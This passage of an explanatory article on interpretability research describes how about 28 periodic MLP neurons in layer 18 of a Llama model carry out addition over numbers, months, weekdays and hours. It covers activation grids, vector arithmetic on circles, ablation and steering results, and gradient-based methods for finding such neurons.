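The output weights give a second measurement of each neuron's period. For every period up to 150, the team trained linear probes to predict the sine and cosine of the sum from the residual stream at the last token. Each neuron's output vector aligned best with the probes for the period at which the neuron fires. This match makes it unlikely that a neuron's periodic firing is a false positive from a search over many neurons.

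All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 sit at the same points on circles with these periods. This may explain the stray 114.

Averaging by the sum worked because the sum was the right variable, as the swaps had already established. If the team had assumed that the model works with months, they would probably have averaged by the answer. The sums 2, 14 and 26 all give February, but they leave remainders of 2, 4 and 1 when divided by 5. Averaging over the February prompts would therefore have mixed three different points on a period-5 wave and cancelled most of it.

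Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays. Moving a weekday sum into an addition prompt gave results that were off by four, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In another experiment, counting Saturday as 0 gave the best fit. A constant error like this shifts a wave sideways without changing its period, so it doesn't undermine the grouping of the neurons. But nobody can yet tell from the numbering alone which weekdays a given neuron responds to.

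### Gate and up values on separate grids

Averaging a neuron's activations by sum shows their period but not how the neuron produces it. The team therefore plotted activation grids, with the starting value on one axis and the added number on the other, and plotted the gate and up values separately.

Neuron 8887 has period 5. It responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the added number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Its gate grid has horizontal stripes and its up grid has vertical ones. Feucht and colleagues call this a split neuron because its gate depends on one input and its up value on the other.

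The grid shows which pairs of remainders activate a neuron, which the average can hide. Five pairs add up to a remainder of 1: 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 2 and 4, 3 and 3, and 4 and 2. If neuron 8887 fired only on the first pair, its average would still peak at sums with a remainder of 1, but at a fifth of its activation on that pair. From the average alone, it would look like a weak detector of the sum, even though it would be a strong detector of one combination.

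Neuron 8409, with period 10, is a mixed neuron. Its gate and its up value each depend on both inputs, which makes a checkered pattern. The up value is negative when the input is seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June, or seventeen hours after 16:00, where both numbers are ten higher than in the first input.

To sort the neurons, the team compared how strongly each gate and up vector overlaps with the subspaces for the two inputs. A neuron counts as split if, for both vectors, one overlap is at least 1.5 times the other. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons are split, but on plain addition all 28 are mixed. Whether a neuron is split therefore depends on the kind of prompt, and grids drawn only for "a + b =" would not have shown the pattern.

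### How the neurons of one period point at the answer

In this account, the neurons compute the sum together. Each one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. On the plane for the neuron's period, that vector is an arrow. The arrows of all the neurons with the same period add up to one arrow, whose angle encodes the remainder when the sum is divided by that period.

An idealised example with four made-up neurons shows why this works. Each neuron has period 5 and multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b. For 6 + 8, the remainders after dividing by 5 are 1 and 3, so the angles are 72° and 216°.

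| Activation | Value for 6 + 8 | Direction the neuron writes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos a × cos b | −0.25 | right | (−0.25, 0) |
| sin a × sin b | −0.56 | left | (0.56, 0) |
| sin a × cos b | −0.77 | up | (0, −0.77) |
| cos a × sin b | −0.18 | up | (0, −0.18) |
| Total | | | (0.31, −0.95) |

The total is an arrow at 288°, four fifths of the way round the circle, matching the remainder of 4 when 14 is divided by 5. The parts of the four activations that depend on a − b cancel in the total.

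The real neurons are less tidy, because the gate's SiLU function cuts off negative values. Llama uses six neurons for period 5. When the team held the added number fixed and changed the starting hour, the combined arrow turned to point roughly at the right remainder each time. For "four hours after 18:00", whose sum is 22, the arrows for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 pointed the right way, while those for periods 50 and 100 had lengths close to zero.

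The short periods help separate the right answer from nearby numbers, as the extra waves did in modular addition. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the period-100 circle but on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. Two neurons handle the distinction between odd and even. Neuron 10297 fires when the sum is odd, and neuron 1712 fires when both inputs are even. Setting only these two neurons to zero moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity.

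### What happened when the team removed them

The team then set the 28 neurons to zero and, in a separate test, all the other MLP neurons in layer 18. They also reversed the sign of the 28 activations. The table gives the model's accuracy in each case.

| Task | Unchanged | The 28 set to zero | All others set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 3% | 0.5% |
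| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% | 15% | 8% |
| Months, adding 13 to 24 | 65% | 24% | 71% | 16% | 8% |
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% | 20% | 14% |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% | 16% | 4% |

Removing the other 14,308 neurons in layer 18 does far less damage than removing these 28, which is strong evidence that the selection found most of what the layer contributes. Most of the 28 neurons' activations swing between positive and negative, so zero is an ordinary value for them, and setting them to zero is less likely to mislead than it can be elsewhere. Reversing the signs of the activations does more damage than removing the neurons, as you'd expect if each neuron's contribution then points the opposite way. The neurons also mattered on rephrased questions, such as one about a flight leaving in a given number of hours.

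The model still gets 24% of additions right without the 28 neurons, compared with 0.5% by chance, so other parts of the network can do some of the addition. When only the 28 remain, accuracy falls from 95% to 86%, mostly on sums in which both numbers are large. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods, which the model needs to tell large numbers apart. A lower threshold might have included them, but also neurons that have little to do with addition.

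The steering results were more mixed. The team used the probes trained on addition to set the circles to a chosen number during a months prompt, and on average the model then answered with the corresponding month. However, they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the intervention largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". For this reason, Goodfire, the company behind the study, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in its plain-language account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

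*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, makes it less likely that the circles are the whole explanation. The researchers tested the model on months questions with sums up to 96, where it scored 36.3%. They then trained it only to place its layer 18 representations of the two inputs closer to perfect circles, not to produce the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as with ordinary training (71.9%).

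But copying just the improved circles back into the original model raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most did recover most of the gain. The training must therefore have changed something besides the circles it targeted. This fits the earlier sign that many errors arise after the addition, when the model converts the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse that step.

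### How far the result extends

All the experiments with the 28 neurons used one model, and the neuron indices don't carry over to others. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as a helix, and proposed that they add using the Clock method, which combines angles. This is evidence that language models generally represent numbers periodically, but not that other models turn months into numbers before adding.

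There is also evidence that related models reuse arithmetic neurons across prompt formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared plain sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction failures.

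The questions were also limited to counting forward, so the study doesn't show what happens with "four months before July" or with questions about the number of months between two dates.

### Which steps a backward pass could replace

Training each subspace already required backpropagation. One subspace took eight rounds over 3,584 pairs, or 28,672 gradient computations, and the team trained one for every layer, task and variable. Gradients can do part of this work with much less computation.

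Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested this directly. They ran 256 prompts per task with one backward pass each, and scored every neuron in layer 18 by

score = |activation × gradient of the log probability of the model's top answer|

They averaged the scores over the prompts and compared the top 40 neurons with those that Feucht and colleagues had found.

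| Task | Known neurons in the top 40 |
|---|---|
| Addition | 17 of 28 |
| Hours | 20 of 26 |
| Months | 13 of 16 |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 |

That is a good result for so little computation, but for addition the list misses 11 of the 28 and includes 23 others. Some of the 23 could be the missing neurons with long periods and some could be irrelevant, but we can't tell which from the scores. Naganna and colleagues deal with this by using gradients only to pick 2,000 candidates per layer, then swapping each candidate's activation to measure its real effect.

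Gradients can reveal an addition mechanism even when researchers aren't looking for one. Shilov and colleagues used them to score neurons on ten million prompts, mostly ordinary text, and grouped neurons that often scored highly together. One group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 turned out to do addition. For example, it was active when the next word was "three" in a sentence about 43 cases, 40 of which were at the border.

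Separate backward passes from the gate and up values could also have sorted the split neurons from the mixed ones. The hours grid, which took 1,152 forward passes, showed that the gate of neuron 8887 depends on whether the hour is a multiple of five, which those backward passes would not have shown.

Gradients also could not have decided between the circle and the sum, because the model needs the words "six" and "August" under both explanations, so both words would get credit either way. Telling the explanations apart took a swap that no ordinary prompt produces. Only the sum explanation predicted that a months question moved into an addition prompt would come out as 14.
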